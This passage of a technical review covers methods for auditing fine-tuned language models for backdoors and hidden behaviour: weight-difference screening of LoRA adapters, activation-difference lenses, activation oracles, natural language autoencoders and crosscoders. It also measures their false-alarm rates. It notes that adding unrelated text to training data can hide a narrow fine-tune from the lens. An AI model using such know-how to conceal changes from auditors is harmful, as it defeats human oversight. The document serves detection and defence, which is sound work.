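Each comparison missed a change that the other found, so an auditor with access to the weights should use both.

### Comparing with harmless fine-tunes

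Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control for each of their five backdoors on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their best weight-based method ranked a word describing the hidden behavior among the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. For most of the backdoors, such words did not rank high in the control.

The exception was a LoRA model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Refusal words ranked high in this model, but they ranked just as high in the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, not that a trigger switched them off. An auditor who examined either model alone would probably have reported a backdoor.

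Harmless fine-tunes are also useful for calibration. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference responded to it. The scores for two unrelated harmless fine-tunes of the same model correlated at 0.78, so they mostly reflected the before model. Khilar therefore ranked each token by how far its score stood out from its usual value in a handful of harmless fine-tunes. With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for each of the 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

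The harmless fine-tunes have to cover different training recipes. Khilar's detector at first flagged two of six harmless models because they were trained with a lower learning rate than the models used for calibration. Rescaling every weight difference to a typical norm removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors in that test. All of these models were small, with at most about half a billion parameters.

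Bao and colleagues' method, TRACE, avoids the assumption that a few directions matter most. They fine-tune the before model on harmful compliance, on refusals and on ordinary tasks, and average the weight differences within each group. They combine the last two averages into a harmless reference, N, and call the harmful one H. They then approximate an unknown weight difference as

ΔW ≈ aH + bN,

where a and b can't be negative, and use a / (a + b) as the score. Given one harmful and one harmless model, TRACE picked out the harmful one 91% to 100% of the time. In one test, the two models had seen the same harmful prompts and differed only in whether they had learned to comply or refuse, and TRACE was right 99% of the time.

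A score based on the strongest singular directions reached only 57% to 66% on the same tests. This result is not a fair test of Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which was designed to flag inputs and uses different matrices. TRACE is biased, though, because the auditor has to know which kind of harm to use as a reference. The retailer could build a reference by fine-tuning the original model on replies that agree with false claims, but that reference would not help find a problem that nobody had thought of.

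### Screening LoRA adapters

Developers often share a LoRA fine-tune as a small file, called an adapter, that others can add to the original model. A site that hosts thousands of adapters can't test each one at length, so a quick check of the weights is attractive.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, including the norm, the largest singular value and its share of the total. They trained a simple classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It made no errors in any of three model families, even though only 1% to 5% of the backdoored adapters' training data contained the trigger. Concentration was more informative than size. Used alone, the share of the largest singular value identified the backdoored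 adapter of a pair 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 57% to 61% for the norm.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but by the 3/n rule, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, a site hosting 10,000 adapters would get about 600 false alarms. The harmless test adapters also came from four of the datasets used to train the classifier. A harmless adapter with one simple, repetitive job, such as adding the retailer's greeting to every reply, might look as concentrated as a backdoor.

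Other screening results show that such classifiers can transfer badly across model sizes and training methods. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple norm statistics perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters for one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Khilar cites another detector that ranked every pair correctly at that size but only 65% of pairs at 7 billion parameters. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports a classifier that was right about every pair when the altered adapters came from one training method but wrong about every pair when they came from another. A site would need to measure its false-alarm rate on harmless adapters that vary as much in size, rank and training method as the ones it hosts.

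### Describing a weight difference in words

After an adapter is flagged, the auditor still has to find out what changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model to explain its own changes, a method they call diff interpretation tuning.

They made 4,760 fine-tunes of one model, each of which brought up a different topic when given a secret code. They then trained a single extra adapter on 4,660 of these, so that any fine-tune with the adapter attached would name its hidden topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?" On the remaining 100 fine-tunes, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. The method also worked with types of trigger that were not used in training, and on higher-rank LoRA fine-tunes.

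The topic adapter did not carry over to other kinds of change. A second adapter, trained to summarize news stories that a model had learned, scored 4.22 on that task, while the topic adapter scored 1.25. The news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic task. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the secret code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. Khilar, Takehi and colleagues (2026) found that a general-purpose frontier model could not identify a fine-tune's purpose by reading its weights.

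Every model in the hidden-topic experiment had a hidden topic, so the false-alarm rate is again unknown. It could be high, because the adapter learned to answer every question with a topic. On the retailer's model, it might name a topic that fine-tuning never taught. To address this, the training set could include harmless fine-tunes with "no hidden topic" as the correct answer. Testing the adapter on other harmless fine-tunes, held out of training, would then show how often it still names a topic.

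## Reading activation differences directly

The activation difference shows how the changed weights affect the model's processing of a particular text. It consists of thousands of numbers, so the auditor needs a way to turn them into words.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the Activation Difference Lens, a method for reading these differences directly. The text used for the comparison can be unrelated to the fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on false baking tips, the lens compared activations on random web pages and produced words such as "culinary".

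### How the lens works

Minder and colleagues run both models on 10,000 web texts and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they average the difference over all the texts x:

δ(j) = average over x of [after activation(x, j) − before activation(x, j)].

They translate each of these five averages into words in two ways. The logit lens puts the average through the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's activations into logits. Patchscope gives the model a pattern to continue, using a prompt that contains pairs of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. Minder and colleagues replace the activation at the question mark with the average difference, and the model then tends to produce words that the difference resembles. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. At the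 most informative position, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

They also steer the fine-tuned model with the average activation difference while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, as strongly as they can without making the text incoherent. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return.

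An AI investigator based on GPT-5 then receives the words and the steered replies. It can ask both models a limited number of questions before describing what the fine-tuning taught. A second language model, which is given the correct answer, grades the description from 1 to 5.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

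| What the investigator had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and five questions | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps, but a grade of 2 requires little. For a model that gives bad medical advice, the investigator can earn it by saying that the fine-tuning was about medicine, without noticing that the advice is bad. Similarly, the investigator could correctly report that the retailer's chatbot had learned from customer-service conversations, which the retailer already knows, and miss the chatbot's new habit of agreeing with false claims.

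### A bias toward constant shifts

Averaging over unrelated texts cancels most of what varies from text to text and keeps whatever fine-tuning adds to every input. Suppose the retailer's fine-tuning adds a "friendly" shift of length 1 to every text and an "agree with the customer" shift of length 10 to one text in 100. In the average, the friendly shift still has length 1, but the agreement shift has length 10 / 100, or 0.1.

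Using only the first five tokens further limits what the method can detect. In these models, an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so a trigger in the tenth word of a text can't affect the activations at the first five tokens. Reading later positions doesn't easily solve this, because Minder and colleagues found that they generally carried less information about the fine-tuning.

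An auditor who suspects a particular problem can partly correct for this bias. The retailer's auditor could compute one average difference on messages with false claims and another on similar messages with true claims, then subtract the second from the first. This would cancel the friendly shift and leave the "agree" shift. But the auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and the lens was supposed to make that guess unnecessary.

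Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents slightly better by always expecting baking, whatever it has just read. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the after model's activation that lay along δ:

new activation = after activation − its part along δ + the before activation's part along δ.

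If the shift is overfitting, undoing it should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting unrelated text. The test used three small models trained on false facts. All three became worse at predicting the training documents, much more than they did when the same replacement used differences between randomly chosen activations. Two of the three also became better at predicting unrelated text. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse, but replacing random directions hurt it about as much, so the test could not isolate the effect of the shift in that case.

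### When the trace disappears

If narrow data causes the trace, broader data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text to the training set. Adding a tenth as much web text weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, the investigator's average grade was 2 or lower in every setting.

This is partly because some models learned the false facts less well from the mixed data. The drop was most noticeable in a Llama model, whose trace vanished with the smallest addition of web text. Learning dropped much less in the other two models, so the lens missed a change that had mostly still happened. Anyone who wants to hide a narrow fine-tune from the lens can therefore add unrelated text, and a developer who mixes data for ordinary reasons may hide one by accident.

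Mixing in ordinary chats was less effective at hiding bad advice. Models trained on the mixture still showed some trace of it, and the investigator with lens results still did better than the one with 50 questions. The models also kept giving misaligned answers, at only slightly lower rates.

Minder and colleagues compared three models before and after ordinary chat tuning, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. They found no clear sign of the tuning in the steered text. The only notable output was seven Chinese phrases from one model, such as "on this basis", and they could not determine whether these were relevant.

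Results for models fine-tuned for a specialism fell in between. The trace was almost absent in models adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images, yet an investigator with only the lens results clearly outperformed one that could ask 50 questions. The investigator lost this advantage when it could also ask five questions. It often named the correct subject after reading the lens results, then got sidetracked while questioning the models, partly because it could send them only text.

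A blank result is therefore useful evidence against a narrow fine-tune on unmixed data, but weak evidence against anything broader. Suppose the lens shows nothing for 10% of narrow, harmful fine-tunes and for 90% of harmless ones. A blank result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, and lowers a 5% probability of an important change to about 0.6%. If the lens also shows nothing for 90% of broad, harmful fine-tunes, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%. The retailer can check its training data to see which case applies, but a company that bought a finished model usually can't.

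Narrow training can also hide broad training. In another test, Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before chat tuning, so the difference included both the chat tuning and the later narrow training. The investigator identified the false facts about as well as in the earlier test. If a developer trains a model broadly and then narrowly, an auditor who compares only the first and last versions will probably see only the narrow training.

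### How the lens could raise false alarms

Minder and colleagues report no test on unchanged models or other null pairs, so the lens has no measured false-alarm rate.

Such a test matters because several steps in the method favor results that look meaningful. The lens rescales every average difference to the typical length of the model's activations, so a negligible difference ends up as long as a large one. For Patchscope, a language model then compares 30 strengths and picks the one that gives the largest set of related words. The investigator must end with a detailed description of the fine-tuning, and the grading scales award points for correct facts but deduct none for false ones.

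Some of the words Minder and colleagues found were misleading. In one Gemma model, Patchscope produced many programming words at the first token even from the model's activations before fine-tuning. An investigator who saw the same words in an activation difference might report that the model had been fine-tuned on code. In the chat-tuning test, the model grading relevance counted tokens such as "import" and "def" from a fine-tuned model's activations as signs of chat tuning. Minder and colleagues classify most of these as false positives.

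### Activation Oracles

An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, can describe those activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens and follow them with an ordinary question. They trained their oracles on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify text, and predict the words before or after a passage. All the training activations came from models before fine-tuning, but the oracles could also answer some questions about fine-tuned versions.

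For models that hid a secret word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, fine-tuning had taught models facts about fictional people, such as their favorite foods. Given only a person's name as input, the oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly.

These results are impressive because the answers appeared nowhere in the input. But about four out of five answers about the secret word were wrong, as were six out of seven about the fictional people. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. The wording of the question can make this worse. "What is the secret word in this text?" implies there is one, so an oracle would probably name a word even for a model without a secret.

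Those tests used activations from the after model alone. To find out what had changed, Karvonen and colleagues gave activation differences to the oracle, asked it to describe "what is happening in this text", and passed ten answers to Minder and colleagues' investigator. They tried this on six bad-advice models whose training data was half ordinary chat. The oracle and the lens both averaged a grade of about 2, meaning the investigator typically identified the subject but not that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure whether higher grades were possible, because most of these models behaved well on other subjects.

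*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that text. Subtracting the before model's activation on the same text should reduce this problem, since it removes much of what the two activations share. Oracles can also be vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of their free-text answers are too generic to check. For example, "a helpful reply to a question" would describe almost any chatbot, including the retailer's.

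### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer in direction to the original, so training needs no labeled examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method for single activations from one model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it can also describe the difference between two models.

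They first checked whether the descriptions change as expected when activations are subtracted and added. For example, subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should produce a description that mentions "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, 80% to 87% of descriptions contained the expected word, depending on the model, and almost none contained the subtracted word.

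They then used 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four models, with a different secret word hidden in each version. They ran each version on 20 prompts unrelated to its secret word, generated four descriptions of each activation difference, and counted a hit if any of the four contained the word. Hit rates were mostly below 30% at tokens within the user's message. The highest rates came from tokens before the message, such as those in the standing instruction to be a helpful assistant. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so an auditor could sometimes recover the word without designing a prompt or having the after model write anything.

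Unlike Minder and colleagues, Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how often the descriptions fitted the wrong model. For each fine-tuned model, they counted how often its descriptions contained the secret words of the other 19. Most words rarely appeared for the wrong model. But for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four original models, "book" appeared in 40% of the sets of four descriptions for versions with a different secret word, and "song" was also common. Even if every set for the "book" model contained "book", the word would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 (1 / 0.4).

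Reading several descriptions contributes to this rate. If the four descriptions were independent, a 12% chance of "book" in each would put the word in 40% of sets. An auditor who read 20 descriptions would then see it at least once 92% of the time. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend inspecting several of the tokens before the message, because the informative one varies between models. Inspecting more tokens also gives stray words more chances to appear.

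Blasi Núñez and colleagues improved the method by training the autoencoder further on activation differences from six of the secret-word models, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven other versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions with the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while most wrong words appeared less than 2% of the time. At those rates, a typical word has a likelihood ratio of about 18 or more. The training also changed which words were unreliable. The autoencoder stopped mentioning "leaf" for every model but began to mention "snow" in up to 12.6% of descriptions of models with other secrets. An auditor therefore has to measure false alarms again after each change to the autoencoder.

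With a smaller bonus, nearly all descriptions, at almost every token, contained words related to the guessing game, such as "hint" or "secret". Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder was describing the game regardless of the input. Every model in the test did play the game, so the detection rate was close to 100%, and measuring detection alone would have made the failed training look successful. The same autoencoder would probably have reported that the retailer's chatbot was hiding a secret word.

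They also tried subtracting points whenever a description named another training model's secret word. The share of correct words rose quickly, then fell, while general talk of secrecy increased. They suggest that describing the game became safer than naming a word that might be wrong. Penalizing false alarms can thus produce vaguer descriptions that are wrong less often but also less likely to tell the auditor what changed.

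Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared the three methods on versions of Qwen2.5-7B that gave bad advice. Each of three investigators received only the results of one method and could not question the models. A fourth received no results but could ask the models five questions.

| Subject of the bad advice | Activation Difference Lens | Activation Oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Questions only |
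|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average grade | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with a label for the format, such as "blog-style article", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The investigator often mistook the repeated format for the main effect of the fine-tuning. All three models had learned to give bad advice, so the grades don't include a false-alarm rate.

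### Measuring how often a description fits the wrong model

All three methods rescale the difference before describing it, and they produce a description whatever its original size, so a fluent description doesn't show that the difference was large. The auditor can report the size separately, using a measure from Blasi Núñez and colleagues that compares how far fine-tuning moved an activation with how much activations normally vary between neutral prompts. For the secret-word versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the median was 0.09 on neutral prompts and 0.30 on prompts that asked for the secret. Measuring the size only on unrelated text would therefore underestimate the change.

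Generating the description several times helps with only some errors. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* describes a method that samples several answers and keeps those that agree. This removes mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but a habit such as mentioning "book" can remain if it appears in most samples.

The more direct check is to compare descriptions across models, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend doing before interpreting any of them. Minder and colleagues' benchmark could include this check if the grader compared each description with the truth about every model organism, not just the one the investigator examined. On their grading scale, an investigator who notices that a bad-advice model gives advice "in a very particular way" gets a 2. That description would earn a 2 for the medical, financial and sports models, so a reader couldn't tell from it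 which one the investigator examined.

The retailer's auditor could apply the same method to 20 harmless fine-tunes of the original model. Suppose the method describes the retailer's chatbot as agreeing with customers too readily. If it describes eight of the harmless models the same way, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.4, or 2.5. If it describes none of them that way, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15% by the 3/n rule, so the auditor could count on a ratio of only about 7, even if the method caught every model with this problem. If one model in 1,000 is changed and missing a changed model is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, holding back the chatbot requires a ratio of about 20. To establish that from descriptions alone, the auditor would need about 60 harmless fine-tunes with no matching descriptions. It would be less work to treat the description as a lead and count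 how often each model agrees with false claims.

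## Crosscoders and features wrongly reported as new

An activation difference combines everything that fine-tuning changed about how the model processes a text. If the retailer's model became both friendlier and quicker to agree, a single description has to cover both changes and may leave out the less obvious one. A learned dictionary splits activations into separate concepts, so an auditor can examine possible changes one at a time, but must then decide which concepts are really new.

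### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, the small open model Gemma 2 2B represents a token as a list of 2,304 numbers, yet it seems to distinguish far more than 2,304 concepts. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that many directions can share the same numbers as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

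A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. For an activation h, it computes how active each latent is:

f_j = max(0, e_j · h + c_j),

where training sets e_j and c_j. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions d_j, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant:

rebuilt h = Σ f_j d_j + constant.

Training minimizes

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × Σ f_j ‖d_j‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers. The first term measures the error. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds a cost for every active latent, so most latents stay at zero on any given input. It includes the length of the direction because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers read the texts that activate it most.

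### From one model to two

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this method to pairs of models. Their crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text and computes a single activity f_j for each latent. It then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate set of directions. Training minimizes

‖error in before model‖² + ‖error in after model‖² + λ × Σ f_j (‖d_j before‖ + ‖d_j after‖).

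A crosscoder is nearly the same as an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' activations joined end to end, but its penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions instead of using the length of the joined direction. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the after model and 0.1 in the before model. The joined direction has length √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so cutting the 0.1 to zero would reduce the ordinary autoencoder's penalty by only 0.005 per unit of activity. The same cut would reduce the crosscoder's penalty by 0.1. Training a crosscoder therefore favors removing short directions much more strongly, which helps separate the latents that belong to one model from those that belong to both.

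If a concept exists only in the after model, a before direction would add to both the error and the penalty, so training should shrink it to zero. This suggests a simple rule, which is to call a latent new if its before direction has almost no length. Minder and colleagues use the score

½ × [(‖d after‖ − ‖d before‖) / (the larger of the two lengths) + 1].

The score is 1 if the before direction has zero length, 0.5 if the two directions have equal length, and 0 if the after direction has zero length. Latents scoring from 0.9 to 1 count as belonging only to the after model, and those scoring from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared. A score of 0.9 means the before direction is a fifth as long as the after direction.

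Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the model Anthropic had fine-tuned it from. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative length, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 of 16,384 latents specific to the chat version.

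The clear grouping made the rule look reliable, but Lindsey and colleagues called their results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents. The rule also depends on inferring from a near-zero before direction that the before model lacks the concept. A missing concept should have such a direction, but Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can also produce one for a concept that both models have.

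### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty can remove a direction that is weak but real. Suppose a latent has an activity of 1 and the concept has strength b in one of the models. With a penalty of 0.3 per unit of length, the crosscoder chooses the length w that minimizes

(b − w)² + 0.3w.

The minimum is at w = b − 0.15, or at zero if b is below 0.15, because a length can't be negative. For example, w is 0.85 when b is 1, and 0 when b is 0.1. In the second case, keeping the true length of 0.1 would add a penalty of 0.03, while setting w to 0 adds only 0.01 in error.

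A concept with a strength of 0.1 in the before model and 1 in the after model therefore gets no before direction in the crosscoder, and the auditor labels it new although both models have it. The table shows how the penalty affects the score at other before-model strengths, with the after-model strength fixed at 1.

| Strength in before model | Learned length in before model | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
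|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a strength of 0.3, the penalty alone moves the latent across the 0.9 line. At 0.1, the latent would cross the line even without the penalty, but the auditor could at least infer from a score of 0.95 that the before model has a weak version of the concept, whereas a score of 1.00 suggests that it has none.

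If this latent stood for "the customer is probably right", fine-tuning would have made the concept ten times stronger, which could be important, but would not have created it.

### Latent decoupling

The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent "the customer is angry" with the same direction, of length 1, on the same texts. A single shared latent with an activity of 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1), or 2. The crosscoder could instead learn one latent with only a before direction and another with only an after direction. These two latents rebuild both activations equally well, and their penalties, 1 × (1 + 0) and 1 × (0 + 1), also add up to 2. The training objective therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and an auditor may find an "angry customer" latent that seems to belong only to the after model.

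A shared concept is more likely to look new when the two models use it on different but overlapping sets of texts. Suppose both models represent anger in complaints, but the original model also does so in news stories and the fine-tuned model also does so in questions about delivery. The clearest dictionary would have three latents, one for complaints and one for each model's additional texts. Two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss and take up less of the dictionary. The fine-tuned model's latent would then look new even though the original model also represents anger in complaints.

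The crosscoder may rebuild the before model's version of the feature from a combination of several other latents rather than a single matching one, which makes the duplication harder to spot.

### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly new latent, with its activity and its after direction, and measures how much of the same pattern is present in each model. For each model, it finds the multiplier β that minimizes

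Σ ‖β × f_j × d_j after − target‖²,

where the sum runs over many inputs. Dividing β for the before model by β for the after model gives a ratio near 0 if the pattern is specific to the after model and near 1 if both models have it equally. The check does this with two different targets.

The error ratio's target is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. The ratio detects complete shrinkage. In the table's second row, the concept has a strength of 0.3 in the before model's remainder and 1 in the after model's, so the error ratio is 0.3.

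The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's rebuilt version of the activation as its target, which allows it to detect latent decoupling. In the example of the two "angry customer" latents, the before latent already accounts for the concept, so none of it remains in the error and the error ratio is 0. But the rebuilt before activation contains the concept at full strength, so the reconstruction ratio is 1.

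Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because latents overlap, so even a truly specific latent explains some of the reconstructed activation of the original model. Dumas and colleagues also describe a simpler, single-ratio version that uses the model's whole activation as the target.

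A concept can pass the check and still be weakly present in the before model. The concept with a strength of 0.1, for example, has an error ratio of 0.1 and would pass. An auditor who wants to use "new" strictly should therefore report the ratios or set a lower limit before testing.

### Limiting the number of active latents

Both artifacts come from the L1 penalty, so Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder that instead uses BatchTopK, a method that limits how many latents can be active. For each batch of n inputs, the crosscoder multiplies every latent's activity by the sum of its two lengths, keeps the activities with the n × k largest products, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, an average of 100 latents are active per input, though some inputs can use more than others.

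BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so it removes the main cause of complete shrinkage. In the one-dimensional example, the crosscoder then minimizes only (b − w)², so w equals b and the scores are those in the "without penalty" column.

It also discourages latent decoupling. An "angry customer" latent shared by both models uses one of the 100 places, while separate latents for each model use two. Training favors the shared latent because the spare place can go to another latent that reduces the error. The same applies when the two models use the concept on overlapping sets of texts. If one latent covers the overlap and each model has another for its remaining texts, only one of the three has to be active on any text. With just one latent per model, both are active wherever the texts overlap. The three-latent version takes more room in the dictionary.

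Minder and colleagues also tried selecting the strongest latents separately for each model. This produced more latents that seemed new, but decoupling affected them more, and the number that passed the check did not rise. Competition between latents therefore seems to prevent false alarms, although it can also exclude real changes that affect only one model.

### What the check found in Gemma 2 2B

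Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, before and after chat tuning. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active at a time.

| Label from the norm score | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the after model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Only in the before model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder labeled 134 latents as new, and most of them passed the check. The L1 crosscoder labeled about 24 times as many as new, but most of those failed. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5.

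BatchTopK's shorter list could have meant that it avoided false alarms by missing real changes. To test this, Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder with the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every limit they set for the two ratios.

They also looked directly for concepts split across two latents. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a latent labeled as new pointed in almost the same direction as one labeled as belonging only to the model before fine-tuning. They found no similar duplicates of the new latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

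The L1 latents most affected by the two artifacts were also harder to interpret, which may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not make sense of most of Claude's model-specific latents. Another possible reason is that latents exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

Minder and colleagues also found this pattern in two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When they checked Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, they found that many of the supposedly new latents showed one of the artifacts, but some were clearly specific to the chat model. All of these models are small, and chat training changes a model much more than a retailer's fine-tuning would.

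### Whether the new latents affect behavior

The check shows whether a latent's pattern is present in the before model, but not whether it matters to what the after model writes. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding selected latents to the before model's activations:

new activation = before activation + Σ f_j × d_j after.

They ran the result through the rest of the after model and measured how much the KL divergence fell relative to the real after model's output probabilities, as in the test of the dictionary trained on activation differences.

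They did this on 512 chat conversations, and looked separately at nine tokens near the start of each reply, where the two models differ more than three times as much as over the whole reply. Adding all the latents cut the divergence in these early tokens by 78% with either crosscoder, so both crosscoders contained much of the difference between the models there.

But the norm score identified the latents responsible only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by norm score and tested the top and bottom halves separately. With BatchTopK, the top half cut the divergence in the early tokens by 50%, and the bottom half cut it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the two halves cut the divergence almost equally over whole replies, and the bottom half cut it more in the early tokens.

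When ranked by latent scaling instead of the norm score, the top half of the L1 latents did almost as well as BatchTopK's in the early tokens. An auditor who already has an L1 crosscoder may therefore not need to train another, as long as they rank its latents by latent scaling and ignore the norm score.

Several latents BatchTopK found are easy to understand. One is strongly active when the user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive when the user says it is in Paris. Another responds to requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with this latent and asked how to make cheese, the model first declined, citing the need for special knowledge and safety precautions, and then gave some general information.

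A latent for false statements would interest the retailer's auditor, but the auditor would still have to read the model's replies, because a model can recognize a false claim and then either correct it or agree with it.

Conversation formatting can also make latents look new. About 40% of BatchTopK's new latents activated mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. These latents may be important, since replacing the before model's activations on template tokens alone reproduced about as much of the chat model's behavior as the most specific half of the latents did. But an auditor who compares a chat model with one that never learned the format should expect many differences on these tokens and not treat each as a separate new behavior.

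### Measuring false alarms

Latent scaling identifies particular kinds of false alarm, but an auditor also needs to know how many latents look new when nothing important changed. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested their own BatchTopK crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model. On their slightly different norm score, where 0.5 again means equal lengths, every latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a meaningful effect on behavior.

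This is reassuring, but identical copies are the easiest null pair because there is no difference between them that the crosscoder could misreport as a new feature. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be a harder test.

Kassem and colleagues also report a 0% false-positive rate across ten model organisms, but they counted a false positive when a method found no latent that explained the trained behavior, which is a missed change. They examined the three highest-scoring latents for each organism, and in most cases only the top one affected the behavior. An auditor who reported all three as new behaviors would often have raised two false alarms.

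The choice of cut-off can also create false alarms. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits its norm-score cut-offs to each training run's own scores, so they differ between runs. If an auditor used this method on scores between 0.492 and 0.506, it might label every latent above 0.503 as new. A cut-off fixed in advance avoids this problem, provided the auditor first puts both models' activations on the same scale. In Gemma 2 2B, the chat model's activations were larger overall, which raised the scores of even the shared latents.

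Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) developed a more demanding test in *ChronoLens*. *ChronoLens* uses crosscoders to study how the language of parliamentary debates changed, comparing languages or historical periods instead of models. They train a second crosscoder on the same data with the labels shuffled, so that no consistent difference remains. They trust the results only if the original crosscoder has at least twice as many specific latents as the shuffled one.

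The retailer's auditor could do the same by swapping the two models' activations on a random half of the texts. If the auditor found 134 new latents with the real crosscoder and 40 with the shuffled one, about 30% of the 134 could be artifacts. Bhatia and colleagues' minimum is fairly lenient, because half of the specific latents in a crosscoder that only just met it could be due to chance.

Shuffling doesn't replace latent scaling, which Bhatia and colleagues also apply. Complete shrinkage happens when one model consistently represents a concept more weakly than the other, and shuffling removes that consistency. A count based on the shuffled crosscoder would therefore be too low for the false alarms that shrinkage causes.

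### New concepts and old concepts in new contexts

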